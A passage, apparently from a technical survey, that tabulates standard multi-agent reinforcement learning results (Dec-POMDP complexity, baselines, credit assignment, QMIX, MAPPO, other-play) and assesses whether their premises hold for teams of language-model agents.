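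Teams have the clearest advantage when the segments are independent. The Dec-POMDP then splits into separate single-agent problems, so the agents have nothing to coordinate and each could train alone on its own reward.

### Result by result

The table lists what each result assumes and what is left of it for language-model teams.

| Result | Premises | Do language-model teams meet them? | What remains |
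|---|---|---|---|
| Some best joint policy uses no randomness | Finite problem; agents forget nothing | Yes, until text drops out of a context window | A best joint policy exists, though nobody can compute it |
| With free messages, a team can match a single controller | Agents share everything at once, without errors, and know the model | Only roughly, when the relevant information is short | A standard for judging teams that can talk |
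| Solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete | Input lists every probability and reward; worst case | No, because nobody can write out the tables | No efficient method finds the best joint policy for every task |
| A baseline doesn't change the average update | Baseline fixed before the response; probabilities add up to 1 | Yes, and nearly so for group averages | The full result, for any number of responses |
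| The joint advantage splits into one share per agent | Expected rewards given the joint history | Yes, but a critic can only estimate the shares | A way to divide credit |
| Updating in turn never makes the team worse | Exact advantages; a limit on change in every state; separate weights; discounting | No | A reason to update agents one at a time |
| QMIX finds the best joint action from individual values | Short action lists; no agent's best action depends on a simultaneous choice | Not for free text; sometimes for menus of commands | An option for simulators with fixed commands |
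| Other-play and off-belief learning avoid arbitrary conventions | Names carry no information | No, because the agents read the names | Cautious play with unfamiliar partners |
| MAPPO and similar algorithms score well on benchmarks | Similar learners; tasks that require coordination | Mostly no | Methods worth trying |
| Teams learn independent segments with fewer samples | Bounded rewards and weights; independent prompts; agents take turns | Partly, depending on the task | A reason to divide work where the parts don't interact |
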